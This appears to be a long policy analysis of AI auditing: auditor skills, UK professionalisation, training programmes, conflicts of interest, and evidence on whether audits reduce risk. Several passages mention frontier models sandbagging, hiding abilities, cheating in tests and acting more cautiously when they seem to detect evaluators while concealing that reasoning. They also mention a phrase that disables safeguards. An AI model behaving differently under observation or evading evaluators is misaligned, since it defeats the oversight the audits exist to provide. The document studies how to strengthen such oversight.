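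A team of specialists can make mistakes that none of its members would make alone. Suppose a statistician reports a failure rate below 1%, and a lawyer concludes that the system meets the legal limit. The statistician knew that all the trials were in English, and the lawyer knew that the law covers every customer, but neither knew enough about the other's subject to notice that the trials left out customers who use other languages. Every auditor therefore needs to know enough about each subject to question a specialist's answer.

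| Subject | What every auditor should be able to do | What one member can do for the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit method | Choose a sample, judge evidence and keep working papers | Lead the audit |
| How AI systems fail | Trace a decision from the data to the user | Inspect or retrain the model |
| Statistics | Explain what a clean test does and doesn't support | Design the test and calculate the uncertainty |
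| Frontier safety and security | Protect secrets; doubt good behaviour in tests | Bring out hidden abilities; test the defences against theft |
| Law and standards | Notice when a legal question arises | Turn a statute into criteria |
| Setting of use | Notice when staff don't follow the procedure | Know the sector and the people affected |
| Ethics and writing | Refuse a conflict of interest; state the limits of a finding | Draft the final conclusion |
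| AI tools | Repeat an important check by hand | Measure how often the tool is wrong |

Some specialists don't need to be auditors. ISO's draft has a separate role for technical experts, who give the audit team specific knowledge, including of a language or culture, but don't act as auditors. A biologist who doesn't know how to keep working papers could still judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. The auditor still has to decide what the biologist's answer means for the audit's conclusion.

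Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms without enough expertise for frontier audits form consortia or hire subcontractors. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. A client could then see, for example, that an auditor with a general certificate and a cybersecurity endorsement shouldn't be the only one judging a test on biological weapons.

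#### Accountants or engineers

Some practitioners interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that people with assurance experience in other fields, such as finance or cybersecurity, were best suited to the work. Several interviewees had a background in financial services, so some of them may have favored people with similar experience. But accountants do bring habits that take years to form. They know why an auditor shouldn't advise a client and then audit the result, and they expect someone else to review their files.

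An accountant would typically make the mistake of approving a bad test because its paperwork is excellent. An engineer is more likely to see that the test is bad, but may spend a week on an interesting flaw that no criterion covers, keep no record of it, and then help the developer fix it. Both can learn to avoid these mistakes. It is probably quicker to teach an engineer to keep working papers than to teach an accountant to find a hidden ability in a frontier model. The accountant has less to learn for a hiring tool, where the calculations are simple and the main difficulties are scope and evidence.

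The Turing Institute's research for the UK government supports training the two groups for different roles. It found that governance audits depend more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Frontier evaluators are also far too scarce to fill every team, and retraining them as governance auditors would leave fewer to run tests. A third group, model risk staff at banks, may need the least retraining. They check statistical models that their colleagues have built, and one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees found such expertise valuable for AI in other fields too.

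### The UK's plan for a profession

Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to turn these skills into a profession. When the government published its AI assurance roadmap in September 2025, about 12,500 people in the UK worked in the field. Firms had trouble finding staff with the full range of skills and relied on in-house training, because outside courses were expensive and often had little practical use. Buyers couldn't easily judge the quality of the available certificates, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

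The government considered certifying people, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market wasn't mature enough for the other two. Certifying a process too early could also suggest that experts agree on methods when they don't. The government planned for a group of outside organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, then work towards professional certification or registration. Auditing could come first because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance.

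This is a reasonable order, but certified people can still work under bad incentives, as Gujarat's auditors did. The code of ethics will help most if it gives an employee grounds to refuse when a firm wants a lenient report, and if the firm can't hand the work to someone who never signed the code.

The consortium began only in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, and BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* gives it an initial period of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the results due in that year, which include the skills framework, the code and a registration process. The founding members include UKAS, the Ada Lovelace Institute and BSI, but no accountants' body. BSI sells certification and BCS sells qualifications, so both could gain from a framework that fits what they already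 offer.

By September 2026 the code and the framework had been started but not finished. *One year on* (2026), by techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework, clear career paths and a professional body among the field's problems. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods, scheduled for spring 2026 in the roadmap, was opening for applications only in September.

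The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has launched a Centre for AI Measurement. In September it asked for evidence to help decide which testing problems to work on first, according to Crick. Buckley (2026) wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* on 30 November that delivery of the roadmap was well under way, and asked the government to support flexible certification pathways. Flexibility would help an engineer and an accountant qualify by different routes, but it could also let people choose the easiest assessment unless everyone has to pass the same practical exercise at the end.

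## What existing training programmes teach

Several organisations already train engineers, accountants and others who want to audit AI before Britain's new profession is established. Their programmes prepare people for quite different jobs.

ForHumanity teaches people to apply its own criteria. Everyone starts with a foundations course on ForHumanity's mission, the roles in its scheme and how an audit under it works. Students then choose courses tied to particular laws, such as the EU's AI Act, the Digital Services Act, India's data protection act or New York City's hiring law. Most of these courses are recorded lectures. The AI Act course goes through every criterion ForHumanity has written for that law.

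BABL AI, the audit firm where Lam and colleagues work, has a broader programme. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, on machine learning, risk assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and audit method. Students who want to become certified auditors must also complete a final project and pass an exam.

DNV, a Norwegian certification company, trains people to audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI. Its course, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System Auditor/Lead Auditor Training*, covers how to plan, conduct, report and follow up an audit.

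ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure information systems, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, candidates must already hold either CISA, ISACA's certificate for information systems auditors, or one of several accounting and internal audit qualifications. Candidates without CISA must also work in IT audit or advice.

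None of these four programmes is specifically about frontier developers. The closest is a course for evaluators, announced in *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, that first ran from February to May 2026. Its 40 participants, all on full scholarships, learned to produce evidence that an auditor could use, but not to carry out a whole audit.

| | ForHumanity certified auditor | BABL AI certified auditor | DNV lead auditor course | ISACA AAIA | *International Programme on AI Evaluations* |
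| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Foundations course first | No prerequisites; basic maths recommended | Should already know the standard and its terms | CISA or a listed audit or accounting credential | By selection; mainly graduate students and decision-makers |
| Hours | No reliable total | Five courses of about two weeks each, then a project | Not stated | No compulsory course; optional one takes about 11 hours | About 150 |
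| Subjects | Audit criteria for one law at a time | Machine learning, risk, governance, statistics, audit method | ISO/IEC 42001 and audit method | Governance and risk (33%), operations (46%), audit tools and techniques (21%) | Ten, including red-teaming, alignment and governance |
| Practical work | None listed | Final project | None listed | None required | A small project in each module; a team study |
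| Examination | Quizzes, then a supervised closed-book exam | Quizzes, then about 40 questions on case studies | Not stated | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes | None stated |
| Renewal | Continuing education; yearly recommitment to the ethics code | Yearly refresher exam, continuing education or both | Not stated | 10 hours of AI education a year | None stated |
| Who stands behind it | The non-profit that writes the criteria | A firm that sells audits | A company that sells certification | A professional association | ValgrAI, a research network in Valencia |

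Some details of these courses are uncertain. ForHumanity's *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems (IAAIS)* lists the first course at 14 hours and €120, but the page still contains placeholder text, so neither figure is reliable. BABL AI's handbook allows one week of full-time study for each course, while its website allows two weeks at the student's own pace. DNV may well hold an exam that its course description doesn't mention. BSI, which has a similar qualification for internal auditors, sets a multiple-choice exam after every module.

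### Law, management and documents

The programmes are strongest on law and management systems. Someone who has finished ForHumanity's course on the Digital Services Act should know what each criterion requires and how to set the audit's scope. ForHumanity's course on employment tools covers more than 65 uses of AI, from looking for a job to leaving one, with specific criteria for each. An auditor who has taken it is less likely to apply the criteria for résumé screeners to software that recommends dismissals.

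BSI teaches students to write factual reports and to assess what the auditee did about the findings. Follow-up matters because a finding reduces risk only if someone acts on it. DNV includes material from a database of millions of its past audit findings. This could help trainees learn where organisations usually go wrong, though most of the findings must concern other standards, since ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023.

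ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 23 tasks, of which 21 begin with "evaluate". Most concern an organisation's policies, programmes or controls, such as who is responsible for a risk or how staff respond to an incident. In an audit of the retailer's refund agent, an AAIA holder should be able to find out who can change the agent's permissions and what the retailer does after a wrong refund.

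BABL AI has published the most complete syllabus on audit method. Students learn the difference between limited and reasonable assurance, the IAASB's five qualities of suitable criteria, and seven ways to collect evidence, including watching staff at work and repeating a control to see if it gives the same result.

### Statistics and testing

Of the four programmes for auditors, only BABL AI's has a course on statistics. It covers sampling, uncertainty and simple tests of whether chance could explain a result. Students also learn to compare the inputs in a test with the inputs a system gets in real use. This could show an auditor, for example, that nobody had tested a refund agent in Spanish even though some customers write to it in Spanish. The course aims to let non-technical auditors talk to specialists rather than do the specialists' work themselves.

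BABL AI's sample exam questions vary in how much they demand. One gives selection rates of 40% for men and 30% for women and asks for the ratio, which is 0.75. It doesn't say how many people applied, and the ratio means very little without that. Another question is much better because it would be hard to answer from memorised definitions alone. Candidates have to name a group that a résumé-matching tool might harm, the feature responsible and exactly how it would cause the harm, then describe the data and the measure they would use to check.

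ISACA's syllabus includes testing techniques and sampling, but its exam is multiple-choice, which can't show whether a candidate can design a test. ISACA also bans calculators from the exam, which rules out most realistic calculations. Passing depends on the total number of correct answers, so good answers on governance can make up for poor ones on audit techniques.

ForHumanity's course descriptions mention reducing bias but not statistics, though a course on New York's bias audits would almost have to cover selection rates. DNV's description doesn't mention statistics or model testing. That omission matters less for an audit of a management system, as long as the auditor doesn't also claim that the model itself works.

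In *BABL AI Announces New AI Test, Evaluation & Red Teaming Specialist Bootcamp* (Werner, 2026), BABL AI describes a growing gap between what governance rules require and what people have the practical skills to test. In response, it offered a five-week course in March 2026 for up to 30 people, at $3,000 each. Applicants took an entrance exam and needed some knowledge of statistics and the programming language Python. The course included attacks on AI systems and case studies of AI agents. BABL AI benefits from saying that this gap exists, but the other syllabuses suggest that it is right.

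### Frontier safety

The evaluators' programme covers frontier models in much more depth than the other four. It has modules on red-teaming, on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers), and on whether a model has the intended aims and stays under human control. Participants also had workshops on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the final project, small teams designed and carried out an original evaluation with expert mentors.

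None of the other four syllabuses mentions sandbagging or hidden model abilities. Some of their broader headings could include related material. For example, ISACA's section on AI-specific threats might cover theft of model weights.

The ten module titles in the evaluators' programme don't include audit method. A graduate might be able to show that a model cheats in tests, but not know how to check whether the safety committee saw those results before it approved the release. Technical safety courses have a similar limit. *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* describes a bootcamp in May and June 2026 that spent one week on evaluating language models, alongside weeks on how models work and how developers train them. A firm that wanted to audit a frontier developer would therefore need to hire people from both audit and evaluation programmes, or train evaluators in-house to keep working papers.

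### Supervised practice and staying up to date

The clearest gap in existing programmes is supervised audit work. BABL AI warns that people who complete its training still need to work with a more experienced auditor, at a firm with a mature system for checking quality. A client who sees only the title "Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor" may not know about this warning. ForHumanity wrote in 2023 that it could imagine requiring degrees and apprenticeships in future. ISACA's entry rules favour people with audit experience, but they may have audited payroll software and never an AI system.

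Mentoring is the nearest thing to an apprenticeship in frontier auditing. MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)* lists two mentors from AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier auditing, in a programme for new researchers. Mentored research can teach judgement that a recorded lecture can't, but it doesn't give trainees practice with an auditee who delays documents or disputes the findings.

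The programmes also differ in how they keep people up to date. An AAIA holder needs ten hours of AI education a year but never has to retake the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA)*, an entry in a US government database of occupations. BABL AI may require a short refresher exam each year. It also tries to teach general frameworks that will outlast particular models, which is sensible because its 2024 handbook still gives GPT-3 and GPT-4 as its main examples of text generators. ForHumanity's closed-book exam tests memorised law, which goes out of date.

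### When one body writes the criteria and certifies the auditors

Suppose a ForHumanity-certified auditor approves a hiring tool that turns out to reject almost everyone over 60. The auditor may have been careless, the course may have been poor, or the criteria may have left out age. ForHumanity would be partly responsible if the course or the criteria were at fault, and it would also be the one investigating, so it would have a reason to blame the auditor.

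ForHumanity has a further conflict of interest, which is financial. Licensed firms must employ people it has certified, so each new set of criteria can create demand for a new course and exam. ForHumanity also depends on those firms' fees, and could lose income if it failed more candidates or suspended more auditors.

ForHumanity has several safeguards against conflicts of interest. It is a non-profit, does not audit anyone, writes its criteria with outside contributors and lets other organisations teach its courses under licence. It also requires audit firms to submit reports and working papers of its choosing for inspection. These inspections are a useful check on the firms, but not on ForHumanity. Although ForHumanity has no shareholders, it still depends on fees to maintain its criteria and train people.

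ForHumanity also expects national accreditation bodies to review its work regularly, both in writing criteria and in certifying people. That would be the best protection, because outsiders would do the checking. But it works only if those bodies agree to carry out the reviews and are willing to criticise the criteria.

Bucheli's *ForHumanity Certified Auditors (FHCA) Code of Ethics* deals mainly with conflicts between auditors and their clients. Auditors must report coercion and conflicts of interest to ForHumanity's ethics committee, and those who hide a conflict may lose their certificate. They must also recommit to the code every year and take quarterly quizzes on it. The code calls auditors representatives of ForHumanity who advance its mission, which may make it harder for them than for an outsider to say that they think a criterion is useless.

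#### How the others compare

BABL AI trains auditors, certifies them and sells audits, and it created the certification mainly to qualify its own staff. *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program* names BABL AI's chief executive, Shea Brown, as the instructor. Brown is also on ForHumanity's board and helped found the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. BABL AI's candidates sign ForHumanity's ethics code, and the company hopes to adopt the association's code later. Because the three organisations share some of the same people, clients can't count their approval as three independent opinions. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field and don't show that anyone acted improperly.

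ISACA has a milder conflict of interest because it doesn't write the laws or standards that AI systems have to meet. But it sells both the exam and the preparation for it, and an exam that rewarded familiarity with ISACA's materials would help sell them. A non-member would spend $1,303 on the exam ($599), the ISACA review course ($549), the printed manual ($105) and the application fee ($50).

An outside body has accredited four ISACA credentials under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people, but ISACA's 2025 guide for AAIA candidates doesn't list AAIA among them. The standard treats offering both training and certification as a threat to impartiality that the organisation must manage. Accreditation would therefore give AAIA candidates and their future clients some assurance that selling the course doesn't affect who passes.

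BSI sells training and also certifies companies. BSI's *Future of trust* says it won't provide consultancy and certification to the same client where this may create a conflict of interest. But a client could pay BSI to train its employees and then to certify the company, which the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 allows if the course is public and generic.

*Audit credibility and LGBTQI rights*, a study of a Swedish certifier that also educates, describes separation of the auditor, the auditee and the standards as the usual principle in certification. In AI auditing, separating the final exam from the teaching would also help. ForHumanity could keep writing and teaching audit criteria while a university or professional body set the practical exam and decided who passed. Candidates would pay more, but ForHumanity would find out whether its courses worked.

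### Whether certified auditors do better work

None of these programmes offers evidence that its graduates carry out better audits than people without the certificate. ISACA argues that its credentials raise pay, help with hiring and add credibility, but these are benefits to the holder. An employer may pay more for a certificate simply because it has no other way to judge an applicant. BABL AI publishes praise from former students, but students who enjoyed a course can still miss faults when they audit. Certification also did not stop pollution auditors in Gujarat from filing false readings.

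A training programme with more good applicants than places could test whether its course improves auditing by drawing lots for the places. Comparing certified AI auditors with everyone else wouldn't settle this, because people who choose to study may already be more careful. Suppose 60 people qualify for 30 places and, after the course, all 60 audit the same practice company, which has ten hidden faults. If those who took the course find 6.5 faults on average and the others find 5, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The organisers would then know that the course helps people find faults, but not whether those people would report them to a client who threatened to hire someone else.

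## Whether audits lower risk

Well-trained auditors should find more faults, but a fault can still hurt people after an auditor has found it. The argument that audits lower risk has five premises:

1. Outsiders find faults that insiders miss or hide.
2. The finding reaches someone with the power to act on it.
3. The auditee then changes something that matters.
4. Readers don't mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement.
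5. Audits keep pace with the systems they cover.

There is evidence from AI itself for the first and third premises, though much of it comes from tests and outside investigations rather than strict audits. The second premise rests mostly on analogy with other industries, as does much of the debate about the fourth. For frontier models, most of the evidence on the fifth premise goes against it.

Even if each of the first three steps worked 80% of the time, companies would fix only about half of their serious faults (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Deterrence depends on the same steps, because a company has little reason to fear an audit that finds no faults or leads to no changes.

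### Whether outsiders find more

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, writes that outside assessments can add expertise and independent methods to a developer's own work.

An audit that uses a different method from a company's own test can reveal errors that the company's figure leaves out. IBM's face-analysis software guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's, and IBM reported that it was wrong about darker-skinned women 3.46% of the time. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers the software gave with more than 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted them all. A customer who relied on every answer would have had far more errors than IBM's figure suggested.

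But independent auditors can also use methods that miss faults. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under the EU's Digital Services Act. It covers how auditors checked the rules on recommendation algorithms, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising. Their methods were inconsistent and often lacked technical depth. The auditors had followed ISAE 3000, an accountants' standard whose usual techniques include reading documents, interviewing managers and repeating a control at a single moment.

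One of their examples shows how such an audit can go wrong. Earlier researchers had set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of its video recommendations to these accounts with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only whether TikTok explains its recommendations would have missed that these explanations were false.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users. An auditor could run some accounts that behave like 15-year-olds and others that behave like adults, then compare the advertisements each group sees. This would test the rule on minors better than interviewing the advertising manager. It would also need agreed criteria, because small choices, such as session length, can change the result.

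Auditors of frontier developers may have too much material to work with. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is a partial counterexample, because it relied on a single document.

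### Whether the finding reaches someone who can act

Miranda Bogen led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit. She wants to know what happens when evaluators find a problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Bogen told Rubio-Licht (2026) that audits need to be accompanied by measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear allocation of responsibilities. New York's hiring law lacks at least the mandatory fixes, since an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool.

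Confidentiality makes the second harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from evaluators' reports, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Some cases will be hard even if everyone is honest. For example, an auditor might discover a phrase that switches off a model's safeguards. The developer should redact it, because publishing it would help criminals. But if no regulator gets the full report, nobody outside the company can insist on a repair.

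The best evidence that the power to act on audit findings matters is the Gujarat experiment, where the factories most at risk of closure made most of the cuts in pollution. By analogy, it seems likely that an AI developer would also respond more to a finding that could delay a release, but no comparable experiment has tested AI auditors with and without a regulator to act on their findings.

### What companies changed

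The best-known evidence on the third premise comes from tests that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran in 2017 on face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sold its product as Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, as *Gender Shades* in February 2018.

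Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first study | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
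| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

In 2018 all five products still made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's error rate for them was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

*Gender Shades* probably caused at least part of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates. Error rates also fell most for darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already low, fell by at most 0.3. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once helped, because none wanted to be the only one that had done nothing.

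The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker. Nobody had run the test on their software in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The researchers also chose Amazon because of its sales to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of being named from other differences between them. *Gender Shades* also contained enough information to rebuild the set of photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to those faces without improving it much for others.

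For its repairs, IBM built a large new collection of faces from photographs on the website Flickr, without the consent of the people in them. Whether police should use face recognition at all also depends on more than its error rate. IBM left the face recognition market in June 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft restricted sales to police, but these decisions followed nationwide protests for racial equality and can't be credited to *Gender Shades* alone.

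The companies audited in *Gender Shades* did not hire Buolamwini and Gebru, could not veto the results, and knew they would be named publicly. The study's success is therefore weak evidence that audits work when the company commissions them and can keep the results private.

A Dutch case comes closer to a commissioned audit. Journalists reported in 2023 that the government's student finance agency seemed to accuse students from migrant families of fraud unusually often. These reports prompted the agency to commission an outside review, which found that its method of choosing students for checks discriminated indirectly. The review led the government to apologise in 2024 and promise about €61 million in compensation.

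In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up harmful algorithms, and found that the owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The campaigns tended to pass through six phases: discovery of the harm, diagnosis, publicity, dialogue with the owner, a decision and the algorithm's end. An audit contributes mainly to diagnosis. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of care at home, and state officials could not explain why. The state gave up the algorithm only about three years later, after a court ruled against it.

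The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. Their public sources may also leave out motives such as cost. But the cases suggest that owners often don't act on a finding until lawyers, journalists or organised victims get involved. *AI auditing* (2024), a survey of audit studies, reports that the studies' findings rarely come with demands for concrete systemic change.

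### Whether audits lend unearned credibility

*AI auditing* also describes "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to obscure its conduct. The company can do this without lying, by publishing an accurate report on a small part of its work and letting readers assume that the rest is equally good.

An audit can increase total harm even if it makes the product safer. Suppose ten hospitals use a diagnostic tool that seriously harms ten patients a year at each hospital, for a total of 100. An audit leads the supplier to fix some faults, and harm at each hospital falls to seven patients. But 40 more hospitals buy the tool because of the certificate, and the total rises to 350. Whether the wider use leaves patients better or worse off depends on whether the tool makes fewer or more mistakes than the doctors it replaced.

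In September 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) set out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment. It warned that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential sources of risk or the harms that affect people most, and it cited New York's hiring law, whose scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour. In a companion piece, CDT adds that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend. According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT is also concerned that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk. A developer could pass an audit for biological weapons risk while its model discriminated against tenants, and a landlord might not notice that the report did not cover discrimination.

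Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard on independence, makes captured evaluations look independent. He says its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Most of the gaps he identifies would be easy to close, but disclosure can't remove evaluators' fear of losing future access, which he also raises. However, these gaps don't show that any evaluator has been lenient.

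The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes AEF-1, has also asked developers for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over 100 signatories. The signatories want developers to let several organisations in, leave them full editorial control, and encourage them to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Published disagreement would make it harder to read any one report as a general endorsement.

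Defenders of limited audits reply that the usual alternative is for the company to assess itself. Insiders do have the advantage of access to the relevant material, as *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, points out. It also treats their assessments as a common starting point for outside ones. But without METR's review, readers would have had only Anthropic's word that the risk was low.

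The case for audits is convincing when readers would otherwise have trusted the company, but much weaker when they would have been cautious. For example, a legislator might drop a bill because AI companies now have auditors, even though an audit may cover only one model and one kind of risk. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in AI, and the concern rests on cases from other industries, such as Enron and the PIP breast implants.

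### Whether audits keep pace

The tightest limit on audits of frontier models is the number of qualified people. A few hundred people work full-time as outside safety evaluators, according to a January 2026 estimate. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team should have every role the development team has, because it can't audit a role it lacks. If each audit team needs 20 specialists and there are 300 available, they could form at most 15 teams. One team for each of the six companies in the White House accord would require 120 specialists, and some of the 300 work for governments or have conflicts of interest.

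Money is less of a problem for the largest developers. The European think tank interface calls the cost of outside assessment minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would add 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. But the same fee could ruin a start-up, which is one reason CDT warns about "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because small ones can't afford to comply. The think tank interface also points out that small firms usually have to accept a big developer's model on the developer's terms and can't demand proof that it is safe. One published audit of the model could serve thousands of these firms.

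Audits are hard to speed up, even with more money. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a developer could release a new model before the audit of the previous one is finished. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about four months later. More staff would help only up to a point, since some tests have to wait for the results of others.

Some methods also become less reliable as models improve. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had identified the user, but newer ones no longer do. An auditor testing a newer model could therefore see unusually cautious behaviour with no sign of the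 reason for it.

Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Samples would help find a model that behaves well only for testers, but not an ability that no user has yet tried to bring out. An auditor would therefore need both samples and tests, which takes still more time.

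These problems are less serious for ordinary systems. The hotel company's résumé tool may change only a few times a year, and a competent analyst can recalculate its selection rates in days. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for most hiring and lending tools if someone rechecks them after an update, but it doesn't yet hold for the most capable models.

### Alternatives to third-party audits

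#### Direct government inspection

Government inspectors don't depend on a fee from the company, and they can have legal power to enter, demand records and order changes. French inspectors uncovered the PIP fraud, which the paid certifier had not detected. A government inspector of AI systems could report a finding directly to an official who can act on it, which would largely satisfy the second premise.

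But governments need the same scarce experts and usually pay them less. Public inspectors can also enforce rules weakly, as New York City's did with its hiring law. How strict they are may change with an election.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, draws on developers' expertise by letting them design their own safety practices, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The paper argues that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. In late November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the governor wanted action within 30 days on proposals for outside oversight and an emergency power to shut models down.

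Other proposals keep private evaluators but change who funds or employs them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. That overlooks government testers like AISI, but is close to the truth for most published claims. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models, according to Rubio-Licht. Rivals have the skills and a reason to look hard for faults, but they also have a reason to steal ideas, or to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment.

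#### Liability without audits

Another option is to let companies choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. This would avoid the problems of lenient auditors and of rules that tie companies to today's methods. A retailer whose AI agent issues wrong refunds already has an incentive to prevent them, because it loses the money itself.

Liability works best when the victim knows who caused the harm and can prove it, and when the company can afford to pay. A rejected borrower may never learn that a faulty model made the decision. After a disaster that killed thousands, a developer might go bankrupt before compensating everyone, and damages would not undo the deaths. Courts would also examine the developer's precautions, and an earlier audit could be some of the best evidence of them. For the gravest risks, liability is therefore more useful when combined with audits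 than as a replacement for them.

#### Limits on development

People who doubt that anyone can show that a very capable model is safe may prefer limits on building one. Their case is strongest where the first and fifth premises are weakest, as with hidden misalignment, because a company can't lose control of a model it hasn't trained.

Limits would also delay benefits such as new medicines, and a legislature could easily set the limits at the wrong level. A cap on computing power, for example, becomes less strict as developers learn to do more with the same amount. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for any such policy, in which acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting for more evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) doubts that anyone can slow the race and looks instead for oversight that doesn't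 need the industry's permission.

Someone also has to check that companies comply with a limit on development. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, he proposed that outside evaluators working within the companies verify it. They would have to detect secret training runs, which is still very difficult. But their task would be better defined than most frontier audits, because they would have to establish how much computing power a company had used rather than whether the resulting model was safe.
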